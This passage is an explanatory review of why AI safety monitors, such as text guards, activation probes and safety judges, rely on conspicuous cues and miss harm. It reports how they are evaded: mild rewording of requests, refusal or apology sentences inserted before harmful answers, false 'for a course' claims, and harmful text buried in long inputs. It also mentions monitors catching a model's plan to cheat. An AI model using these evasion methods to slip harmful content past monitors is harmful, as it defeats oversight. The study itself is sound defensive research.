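# Safety monitors that rely on one conspicuous cue and miss harm elsewhere

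## What does it mean for a monitor to rely on one cue, and how does training cause it?

A safety monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activations and flags what looks harmful. Companies add monitors to large language models because safety training does not make a model refuse every harmful request. Most monitors are classifiers. Developers label examples as harmful or harmless, then train the classifier until its outputs match the labels. The labels do not specify what makes an example harmful. If nearly every harmful example contains violent words, a classifier can match the labels by responding only to those words.

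A cue is any feature that a monitor can respond to, such as a word, a phrase or a tone. A monitor relies on a cue to the extent that its verdict changes when the cue changes but the harm stays the same. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the input harmful or harmless.

### The kinds of monitor and where they sit

A text guard is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. It usually checks each request before the protected model receives it, but it can also check the model's answer. Well-known examples include Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Some newer guards reason from a written policy that the operator supplies with the text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such guards and acknowledges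 that they are slow and take a lot of compute to run on everything. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model checks, and sometimes runs that model after the fact so that users do not have to wait. The reasoning model may therefore never check an input that the small classifier passes over, so any cue the classifier relies on becomes a weakness of the whole system.

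An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the protected model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini. Probes need little extra computation, because the protected model computes the activations anyway. They also combine well with slower monitors. A probe can classify the inputs with very low or very high scores, and a prompted language model can check the uncertain ones in between. In the DeepMind tests, this cascade used the language model on fewer than 10% of inputs and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Here too, the language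 model never checks a harmful input that gets a very low probe score.

A chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that reads the intermediate reasoning many current models write before they answer or act, and looks for misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. It runs while the model works, ideally catching misbehaviour early enough to stop an action before it takes effect. The monitor's evidence is reliable only if the written reasoning is accurate. OpenAI warns that the reasoning its safeguard models produce can contain hallucinated content, including policy language that differs from the policy they were meant to apply.

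### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A monitor typically produces a score and flags any input that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Because harmless traffic vastly outnumbers harmful traffic, operators tend to fix the false positive rate first and accept the resulting recall. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and did not change it afterwards. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

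AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is widely used but can mislead. In Karne's tests on harmful requests that only implied their aim, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 but flagged only 54% of the requests. Most of them scored above a typical harmless prompt, but nearly half scored below the threshold, which was set so that only the top 1% of harmless prompts would be flagged.

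Whether a monitor improves on the model's own refusals also depends on which prompts were used to set its threshold. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), one probe with a threshold set on clean harmless prompts, at a false positive rate of about 1%, flagged 79% of the jailbreak prompts that the protected model had answered, an apparently large gain over the refusals. The comparison changes when the threshold is set on harmless prompts reworded in the same way as the harmful ones, with the false positive rate matched to the rate at which the model itself refuses them. Under this threshold, Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with averages for harmful and harmless prompts, caught less than the refusals did in 13 models when it read the end of the instruction, but more in 12 models when it read a later token.

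A monitor that relies completely on one cue can get excellent scores on data like its training data. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs, and 950 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones carry the cue. A monitor that flags an input exactly when the cue is present has a recall of 95%, a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.97, counting ties as half.

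A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a monitor was trained on and those it receives in use. If traffic shifts so that only 30% of harmful inputs carry the cue, the same rule's recall drops to 30% and its AUROC to about 0.65. The false positive rate stays at 1% because the harmless traffic has not changed. The number of alarms hardly changes either. If a million inputs contain 100 harmful ones, the monitor raises 10,094 alarms before the shift and 10,029 after it, a fall of 0.6%. An operator who watches the alarm count and complaints from wrongly blocked users has almost no way to notice that the monitor now catches about two thirds fewer harmful inputs.

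### Ways to miss harm

The worked example shows a missing alarm cue, where a harmful input lacks the feature that raises the score. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that text guards often depend on specific keywords that happen to go with the labels in training, and that they perform considerably worse when the distribution of keywords shifts. The cue can also be broader than a set of words. Karne studied explicitness, which is how openly a request states a fixed aim, and found that every monitor tested flagged more requests as the wording grew blunter. Relying on a cue also causes false alarms on harmless text, such as when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process and the word "kill" alone triggers the guard.

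In other cases the harm is visible, but a reassuring cue outweighs it. Suppose a monitor adds up evidence, and harmful content contributes +3 to the score while an apparent refusal or a cautious tone contributes −5. The total is −2, so the input passes even though the monitor detected the harm. Training can accidentally teach a monitor to rely on such a cue. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with and without 1,350 extra requests that sound alarming but are safe, a standard remedy for guards that flag too much. The guard trained without them caught 42% of the held-out harmful requests that were indirectly worded and that the protected model would answer, compared with 4% for the guard trained with them. The added requests were mostly indirect in style and all labeled "safe", so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

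A short harmful passage can also disappear in a long input, and this requires no misleading cue at all. The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the mean:

f = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ holds the activations at token j, and w is the probe's list of weights. Let 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and all other tokens −1. In an input of 100 tokens the mean is +4.5. In an input of 900,000 tokens it is −0.9994, which no practical threshold could separate from a harmless input. Kramár and colleagues measured something very close to this. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed among whole code repositories. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9.98% and 87.88%. Both had trained on short inputs only. The fault here lies in how the probe combines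 its evidence, and a monitor with an ideal notion of harm could still have it.

### Shortcut learning

The idea that a classifier can succeed for the wrong reason is much older than safety monitors. Psychologists who study animals call this unintended cue learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe rats that seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze, but could no longer do so once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. The paper groups various machine learning failures under the name shortcut learning, and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

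Their toy example shows why testing on data from the same source as the training set misses the problem. A small network learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes changed places it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and one on position. All three also fit a test set from the same source, so the score can't show which rule the network has learned. Similarly, testing the monitor with 95% recall on a held-out tenth of its labelled data would confirm the 95% without showing which rule the monitor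 has learned.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that enlarging the dataset does not reliably help, because the cue is still systematically linked to the label if the added data is collected the same way.

### Simplicity bias

Shortcut learning does not explain why a network learns the cue when it could also learn the real property. Part of the reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. For years researchers cited this tendency as a virtue that explained why huge networks do not just memorise their data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined it precisely and showed its drawbacks. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that needs one straight piece is simpler than one that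 needs four.

They then built datasets in which several features predicted the label perfectly and differed only in simplicity. In one, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Networks trained on these pictures used the digit and ignored the vehicle. In another dataset, the simple feature could classify at most 95% of cases correctly while the complex ones allowed a perfect score, but networks still relied only on the simple one. The networks also stayed confident when all the complex features contradicted it. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, used pictures made of four blocks, each sufficient to predict the label, and trained 32 ordinary networks in each of five runs. Every network used only the digit and scored no better than chance on the other blocks. When a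 penalty was added to make the networks differ from one another, some did use other blocks.

"Available" is a more accurate word than "simple" for the cues that networks favor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work had conflated: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. Availability depends, among other things, on how large the feature's signal is or how often it is repeated. In the paper's synthetic data, networks preferred a less predictive feature once it was sufficiently more available. For a text guard, a blunt word is much more available than an aim that emerges only from the combination of several innocent sentences.

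Hermann and colleagues measure bias by subtracting the statistically optimal classifier's reliance on a cue from the trained network's. They count only the excess as bias because even the optimal classifier makes some use of a cue that correlates with the real property. Harm words do indicate harm, so a guard that gave them no weight would perform worse. Current monitors are at fault only if they give harm words more weight than is optimal, or if they have no other cue to use when harm words are absent.

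### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation can leave a network without other features to rely on. It follows from the loss, the penalty that training reduces. Let s be the score that a monitor gives to a harmful training example. The logistic loss for that example is −log σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into a probability of harm. The slope of this loss has size 1 − σ(s), which scales the example's effect on the monitor's weights. The size is 0.5 at s = 0, where the monitor gives a 50% probability of harm, 0.12 at s = 2, and about 0.018 at s = 4. By then the example has almost stopped contributing to training, whichever feature raised its score.

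Suppose a monitor has two features, a cue with a signal of size 4 and harmful content with a signal of size 1, because content is harder to extract. The monitor's score is the sum of each signal times its weight, and both weights start at zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so the cue's weight grows four times as fast as the content's. Because that weight also multiplies a signal four times as large, the cue's contribution to the score grows sixteen times as fast. When the score reaches 4, the cue supplies about 3.76 and the content about 0.24. Removing the cue lowers the score to 0.24, a 56% probability of harm, although the input is just as harmful.

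The 50 harmful examples in 1,000 that lack the cue keep pulling on the weight for content at nearly full strength, but there are few of them. At the start, all 1,000 examples pull on that weight with a combined strength of 500. Once the monitor has learned the cue, the 950 examples that carry it contribute about 17 and the other 50 a little over 20. The monitor now learns about content at less than a tenth of the original pace, and more than half of the remaining pull comes from the 50 examples without the cue.

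Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where they derived a version based on how often features occur. Suppose every example of a class contains one feature, a tenth of them also contain a second, and neither feature ever occurs outside the class. The second feature alone is then perfect evidence of the class. But if training stops once the network assigns at least 99.99% probability to the correct class for every training example, it assigns at most 72% to that class for an input with only the second feature. If only one example in a hundred contains the second feature, the maximum is 52%. The proof requires strong simplifying assumptions about the data, so they also trained an ordinary deep network on a standard dataset in which they had brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture. The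 network classified altered test pictures with 100% accuracy but unaltered ones with 43.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It had not learned to use whiskers and ears, though they were present in every training picture.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalised the argument. It defines a feature as starved when strengthening another feature lowers the trained network's response to it, and proves that this happens in a simplified model with two coupled features of unequal strength. In a small demonstration, a network trained on two curved clusters of points normally learned a curved boundary between them. After a slight shift made it just possible to separate the clusters with a straight line, the network used only the horizontal axis. Neither longer training, a different optimiser nor common regularisers restored the curved boundary.

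This account has limits. Hermann and colleagues found little excess reliance in linear models, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to introduce it, and deeper networks were worse. In the two-feature calculation above, the 50 exceptions would eventually correct much of the error. The evidence also comes largely from artificial pictures. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a "feature", which forced earlier researchers to use semi-synthetic data where the features are obvious. Finally, none of the theorems covers text guards, which start from language models already trained on an enormous amount of text.

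When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests and a set of ordinary harmless ones, its false positive rate on harmless questions that contain a harm word rose from 0.4% to about 14%. None of the harmless training examples contained such words, so the model learned to treat the words alone as evidence of harm. Shortcut learning predicts this result, which here appeared in a large pretrained model after one pass over the data. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeats the explanation that examples a model has already learned produce tiny gradients, and knows of no generic solution to the problem in earlier work.

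### How to test for reliance on a cue

The most direct way to test whether a monitor relies on one cue is to insert or remove the cue, keep the harm fixed, and record whether the verdict changes. Shah and colleagues formalised this for their joined pictures by randomly shuffling one part across examples while keeping the labels fixed. If accuracy falls to 50% when the digits are shuffled but stays the same when the vehicles are shuffled, the network relies only on the digits. Yunis used a harsher variant, replacing each digit with the digit of the opposite class, and a normally trained network then got nearly every picture wrong.

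This test is harder with text, because an edit that removes a cue may also remove some of the harm, which would make a lower score correct. Karne had 647 harmful requests written at three levels of explicitness. Two language models verified that the aim had not changed, and human annotators confirmed it. When the protected model refused a blunt request but answered a softer version, two independent graders judged the answers against the original request. For 86% of these requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. Given those checks, most of this difference must come from the wording.

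A second approach steers the guard's activations instead of changing the text. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions of a request, then added that change while the guard processed other indirect requests that the protected model answers. The guard normally flagged 26% of these requests. It flagged 57% with a fifth of the change added, 91% with half, and 100% with all of it. A random change of the same size had no real effect, so the guard was not simply reacting to any disturbance. Two further controls give stronger evidence that bluntness alone can change the verdict. After Karne removed the part of the change that lay along the guard's internal direction for harm, adding the change at full strength still led the guard to flag 85%. A change computed from harmless prompts, reworded from indirect to blunt, led it to flag 96%.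 Karne considers this consistent with the other results but not proof, because it concerns one guard and one kind of intervention, and information about harm may lie along directions that the subtraction did not affect.

Steering shows that a cue is enough to change a verdict. To find out whether the monitor needs the cue, researchers set the output of a neuron or an attention head to zero, or erase one direction from the activations, and check whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the monitor may still rely on the cue, because networks store the same feature many times over. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) trained a network on coloured digits and found that, of the 32 units that fed its output, 26 tracked colour and 4 tracked shape, although shape was the better guide to the label. Disabling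 one colour unit would leave 25 others in place.

In the same experiment, the network did represent shape, but its output followed colour more closely, and its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 59.1% once colour no longer went with the digit. Addepalli and colleagues show why with a short calculation. If one feature appears five times among the inputs to the final layer and an equally good feature appears once, the classifier with the widest margin gives the repeated feature five times the total weight. Finding information about real harm in a monitor's activations therefore does not by itself show that the monitor's verdict depends on that information.

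Attention maps can mislead in a similar way. They colour each word by the attention the model gives it, which doesn't show how much the word contributed to the verdict. An attention probe's score, for example, is a sum over tokens of attention weight times value, where the value is what the token would add to the score if it had all the attention. A token with 90% of the attention and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09. A token with 5% of the attention and a value of 20 contributes 1.0, more than ten times as much, but barely shows on the map. Values can also be negative, so a highlighted phrase may have lowered the score. Maps are even harder to interpret in a full language model, because by the later layers each token's activations already include information from earlier tokens. An attention map also describes only one input, so it doesn't show what the score would have been without a given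 word.

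## Which words and phrases sway text guards and safety judges?

Researchers have measured false alarms from alarm cues and misses from reassuring cues in both text guards and safety judges. Safety judges are language models that grade other models' answers as safe or unsafe, usually to score a benchmark rather than to block anything.

### Alarm words

Tasawong and colleagues started from the guards' training data. For each word w and label y, they computed a quantity called local mutual information:

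LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The logarithm is positive when the word occurs with the label more often than chance would predict, and the factor in front gives more weight to common words. Suppose half of the training text is harmful. A word that makes up 1% of the text, with 90% of its occurrences in harmful prompts, scores 0.0053. A word a hundred times rarer that occurs only in harmful prompts scores 0.00007. The measure therefore favors common words that occur moderately more often with one label over rare words that occur almost only in harmful prompts.

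In WildGuard's training data, the strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and small words used in questions. The signs of a harmful prompt included verbs that request a piece of writing, along with ordinary articles and prepositions. These features are unrelated to harm. Much of the data is synthetic, and the generated safe prompts tend to be questions, while the harmful ones tend to be commands.

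To test whether guards respond to these words, Tasawong and colleagues made prompts entirely from words on the harmful list. Unconnected words contain no request, so a guard should let them pass. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard raised more false alarms as the number of listed words grew, in contrast to prompts made of random words. Words from the safe list caused misses. When they accompanied 683 harmful prompts, NemoGuard's misses rose from about 40 to 135 and WildGuard's from about 5 to 20.

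Safe-list words swayed NemoGuard more than WildGuard, even though NemoGuard's list is much weaker evidence of safety in its training data. Words on that list make up 28.8% of a safe prompt and 24.8% of a harmful one. In WildGuard's training data, the shares for its own list are 33.0% and 9.6%. Counting words in the training data is evidently not enough to predict how much a guard will rely on them.

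The paper also compares the mix of words in six public test sets with the mix in WildGuard's training data. In five of the six, even the safe prompts contain more words from the harmful list than from the safe list. The exception is XSTest, whose safe prompts are questions that merely sound dangerous. WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, was 98.4% on XSTest and between 39.9% and 68.8% on four of the other sets. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a test set contains, so it is fairer to compare false alarms. The figures work out to about 3 false alarms on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and about 45 on JailbreakBench's 100 safe prompts, which are phrased as commands. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that were flagged, stayed between 85% and 99% across the six sets.

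Keywords alone do not explain two of the comparisons. WildGuard's precision was 92.6% on its own test set and 39.9% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, even though the safe prompts in both have nearly the same mix of words. Safe-list words make up 36.2% of the harmful prompts in XSTest and harmful-list words only 13.5%, roughly the reverse of the training data. A pure keyword detector would miss most of these prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5%. The words therefore influence its verdicts but do not determine them. They also provide some real evidence, since subtracting an estimate of their effect from the scores reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

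### Defences against prompt attacks

Filters against prompt injection have a longer record of this kind of false alarm. Prompt injection is text that tries to replace an operator's instructions with an attacker's, often from inside a web page or document that the model reads. *InjecGuard* (2024) reported that leading filters had learned to flag text simply because it contained certain words common in attacks. It introduced NotInject, a test set of harmless sentences that contain such words.

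Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five separate filters, as well as Llama 3 and Mistral models that they had fine-tuned with two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign. The fine-tuned models are not strictly monitors, because they refuse requests themselves, but like monitors they learn from examples of both attacks and ordinary requests. Every input was harmless, so the study measured false alarms and lost usefulness, but not missed attacks.

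Position had the largest effect. In the training data, attacks tend to come late in the prompt. Li and colleagues put two exam questions in one prompt, asked for answers to both, and counted refusals for each. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second questions. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% and 89.6%. Without a defence, neither model refused more than 4% in either position. The other two combinations refused 34% and 62% of second questions, so the effect varies widely with the pairing of model and defence. When the prompt held five questions, Mistral with StruQ answered all of the first questions, 61% of the second and 55% of the fifth.

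Li and colleagues state in their abstract that a single trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50%, which matches their result for one filter, LakeraGuard. It rejected 9.1% of a large pool of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing three trigger words each. But the two sets of prompts differ in more than the trigger words. Li and colleagues also ran the filters on the 113 prompts with the trigger words removed, which is a much better test. LakeraGuard still rejected 47.7%, so the words account for about 11 points of the 49-point gap. ProtectAIv2's rate fell by 30 points, from 53.9% to 23.8%, and PromptGuard2's fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. Deepset rejected about 87% with or without the words, which suggests that it rejects almost any prompt of this kind. The fine-tuned models were less sensitive. On the prompts with trigger words, their refusal rates were at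 most 12.4 points higher than those of the same model without a defence.

Unfamiliar topics are the third proposed shortcut, and the evidence for it is weak. The defences' training data consist mainly of attempts to override instructions, and the fine-tuned models did worse on exams in science, mathematics and general knowledge. However, the experiment measured lost accuracy rather than rejections, and it had no matching set of familiar topics for comparison. Most of the reported averages are also identical to those from the two-question prompts, so they include the later questions that the models refused because of position. On first-position questions alone, Mistral's accuracy on MMLU still fell from 45.5% to about 30% under either defence, and Llama 3's fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar topics from the possibility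 that fine-tuning makes the models worse at exams in general.

Current text guards are mostly not misled by the trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives false positive rates on NotInject for prompts with one, two and three of them, with 113 prompts at each level. IBM's Granite guard was the most affected, rising from 1.8% (2 prompts) with one word to 10.6% (12 prompts) with three. Qwen3Guard rose from 0% to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4 from 0% to 2.7%, while ShieldGemma had no false alarms. These results don't rule out shortcuts, because the guards' main job is to recognise harmful content, and words that mark an injection attempt may never have been good predictors in their training data.

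### The refusal cue

A guard that checks answers can use a different cue, the language a model uses to decline. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets used to train such guards. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals are labeled "unharmful", while 78% of the 10,635 answers that comply are labeled "harmful". In GR-Train, the dataset behind the GuardReasoner family of guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

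Developers often collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without such training, which don't. The labels may all be correct, but the data lack answers that contain a refusal and then give the harmful material anyway, so nothing in WildGuardMix penalises a guard for treating refusal language as proof of safety.

Feng and colleagues then tested nine guards on answers that human or benchmark labels mark as harmful, 282 from WildGuardTest and 394 from the Aegis2 test set. They inserted one refusal sentence at the start, middle or end of each answer and left every word of the original in place. They used three such sentences, based on the commonest refusals in WildGuardMix. Three control sentences went in at the start in the same way: an announcement that the answer follows, a neutral remark about safety and an irrelevant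 fact. The main measure is a detection failure rate:

failure rate = (harmful answers flagged before, but passed with at least one of the three cues) / (all harmful answers)

The failure rate counts an answer if any one of the three sentences flips the verdict, so it is higher than a single sentence would usually produce. Its denominator also includes answers that the guard had already missed, so the rate understates the share of correct detections that the sentences undo. WildGuard flagged 67.4% of the WildGuardTest answers before any insertion and had a failure rate of 37.7%, so the sentences undid 56% of its correct detections. If each answer carried whichever sentence worked, recall would fall to 29.7%.

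The table gives the results for sentences at the start of WildGuardTest answers. All of the flips are misses.

| Guard | Training data | Recall before | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
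| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2, with reasoning | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The most effective single sentence accounts for WildGuard's full 37.7%, so the result doesn't depend on counting three sentences together. For GuardReasoner 1B, the best single sentence flipped 17.4%, and the rate rose as Feng and colleagues tried more, reaching 28.1% with six. The controls matter most in the lower half of the table. For Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B, refusal language at the start flipped only about two percentage points more than sentences without a refusal. Much of the apparent refusal effect in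 these two guards may be general sensitivity to changes in the text.

Failure rates were sometimes higher when the sentence was placed elsewhere. On the Aegis2 test set, WildGuard had a recall of 84.8% before the sentence was added, but its failure rate reached 59.4% with the sentence at the end of the answer. In the same position, Llama Guard 3 8B, which looks fairly robust in the table, had a failure rate of 23.9%, and its 1B version had one of 39.1%. The controls covered only the start position, so it is harder to say how much of the failure at the end is due to refusal as such.

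Smaller models were usually affected more. In each of the three families that came in two sizes, the smaller version's failure rate was 6 to 7.5 points higher than the larger one's, averaged over both test sets and all three positions. The larger version had the higher failure rate in two of the eighteen individual comparisons.

The guards trained on Aegis2 stayed close to their control rates. That dataset includes 5,200 added synthetic safe answers that refuse outright, offer other help, explain the harm or steer the conversation elsewhere. None of these additions is a refusal followed by harm, but they make refusal language less common among safe answers, which may be enough to weaken the shortcut. However, the guards also differ in base model and training method, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

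Feng and colleagues tested whether guards were just matching a familiar string by breaking the refusal sentences into parts. In WildGuard, a fragment with the sentence's ordinary words but without the refusal flipped no verdicts. A bare statement of inability flipped its verdict on 4.6% of the answers, the complete refusal on 21.4%, and the complete refusal with an apology on 37.7%. Three other refusals with different wording also worked on every guard tested. The guards seem to respond to how fully a sentence expresses refusal, which is part of its meaning but the wrong basis for judging harm.

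Mistaking the whole answer for a refusal explains only some of the guards' errors. Five of the guards report separately whether an answer refuses. When a refusal sentence flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, it also flipped the refusal verdict 61.6% of the time, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3Guard 8B. In the remaining cases, the guard still classified the answer as complying with a harmful request but passed it as harmless. The two verdicts appear to depend on partly different components, and Feng and colleagues could suppress those behind the shortcut without making the guards much worse at recognizing real refusals.

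### Apologies and other cues in safety judges

Many general-purpose language models show a similar bias when acting as judges, even though they have not been fine-tuned on WildGuardMix. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models from five families to pick the safer of two answers or call them equally safe. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics. They tested five superficial features: an apologetic refusal before the answer, a made-up authority, a friendly closing offer of help, wordier phrasing and the order of the two answers.

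In one test, judges compared each answer with a copy that differed only in an added feature, such as an apology or a citation of an authority, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons won by the altered copy minus the percentage won by the original. For the apology, nine of the 11 judges scored between +39 and +97, with GPT-4 Turbo the highest. Command R Plus showed almost no preference, at −2, while the smaller Command R scored −49, meaning it favored the answer without the apology. Most judges also favored the original when the altered copy cited an authority.

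The effect shrinks when the answers differ in substance. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took pairs of answers from two different models, added the feature to all of one model's answers, and measured the change in that model's win rate. Adding an apology changed the win rate by up to 15 points, again with GPT-4 Turbo, and by more than 2 points for nine judges. The order of the answers had a larger effect, of up to 29 points, while wordiness and the friendly closing hardly mattered. Repeating a run changed win rates by less than 1 point, so the larger shifts are not noise. These numbers measure preferences between answers and can't be converted into misses or false alarms. In a comparison, though, a model that apologises before complying can look safer than one that complies without apologising.

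Judges that agreed more with human raters were not reliably less swayed, and agreement ranged from 62% to 71%. Held-out test sets have the same problem. If most of the safe answers in the human-labelled data contain an apology, a judge that responds to apologies will agree with the humans. Reading a judge's explanations may not help either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested general rather than safety judging and found that irrelevant labels, such as an answer's supposed date, changed verdicts, but the written reasons rarely mentioned them.

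The published effects of wording and style on whether a judge calls a single answer "safe" or "unsafe" vary widely. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) was more tightly controlled. It tested eight judges on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, adding fixed sentences without altering the answer itself. The study also had most of the unaltered answers graded three times to measure how often each judge disagreed with itself, and counted an effect only if it exceeded that noise.

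A refusal placed before a harmful answer, with a hypothetical framing, flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, against a noise level of 0.5%. The same text flipped 8.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. No added sentence changed the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b by more than its own noise level. DeepSeek's judge disagreed with itself 4.8% of the time, so its flip rate of at most 3.5% was indistinguishable from noise. These percentages are shares of the answers a judge had caught, so the comparable WildGuard figure is 56% rather than 37.7%, though the answers and the inserted text were different.

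Llama Guard 4 was particularly vulnerable to a false claim that the material was for a course. The claim flipped 12.3% of its correct verdicts, and nearly all of those flips recurred in each of three repeats. GPT-4o-mini flipped only 1.0% under the same claim. Sentences that only added a cautious or moral tone had much smaller effects, about 2% on average for these two judges and 0.6% or less for the other language models.

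Some reassuring language made the models flag more harmful answers. With a disclaimer in front, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 10 harmful answers that it had previously passed, and it passed none that it had previously flagged. Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 that it had previously passed when a moralising sentence was added at the end. These new verdicts were correct, but they depended on wording that had no bearing on the harm. Sentences meant to make refusals sound dangerous caused few false alarms in any of the language models, at most 2.3%.

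Two annotators checked 100 of the flips and confirmed that 90 were the judge's errors. The other 10 came from wrong labels in the source benchmark. The choice of models is less reassuring. Apart from the two dedicated guards and a simple keyword rule, all the judges were small or mid-priced models, and the answers came from models two generations old.

Zhou and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini with a second grading prompt, which told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only whether specific, usable harmful content was present. Flips caused by the refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt already included an instruction to judge content rather than tone and a warning that an answer which opens with a refusal can still be unsafe. The shorter instruction worked better on the same model and the same answers, so at least this judge was already able to recognise the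 harm.

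## How much harm goes unflagged when a request is worded mildly?

To measure how much monitors depend on explicit wording, Karne collected 714 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to help produce versions of each at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version names it in neutral words, and the blunt version names it without softening it. Each request's original wording was kept as the version at whichever level it fitted. That was the indirect level for only 14 requests in the final set, so the model wrote nearly all the indirect versions.

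Claude Opus 5 and a second model then scored how explicit each version was and checked that it still asked for the same thing in the same detail. One of these models had also written the versions, so the human check is stronger evidence. Two annotators each compared the three versions of 100 requests. They judged the request unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They put all three versions in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, against 17% for guessing, mostly because they rated the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. This is good evidence that the indirect wordings are milder than the other two, but poor evidence that the direct wordings are milder than the blunt ones.

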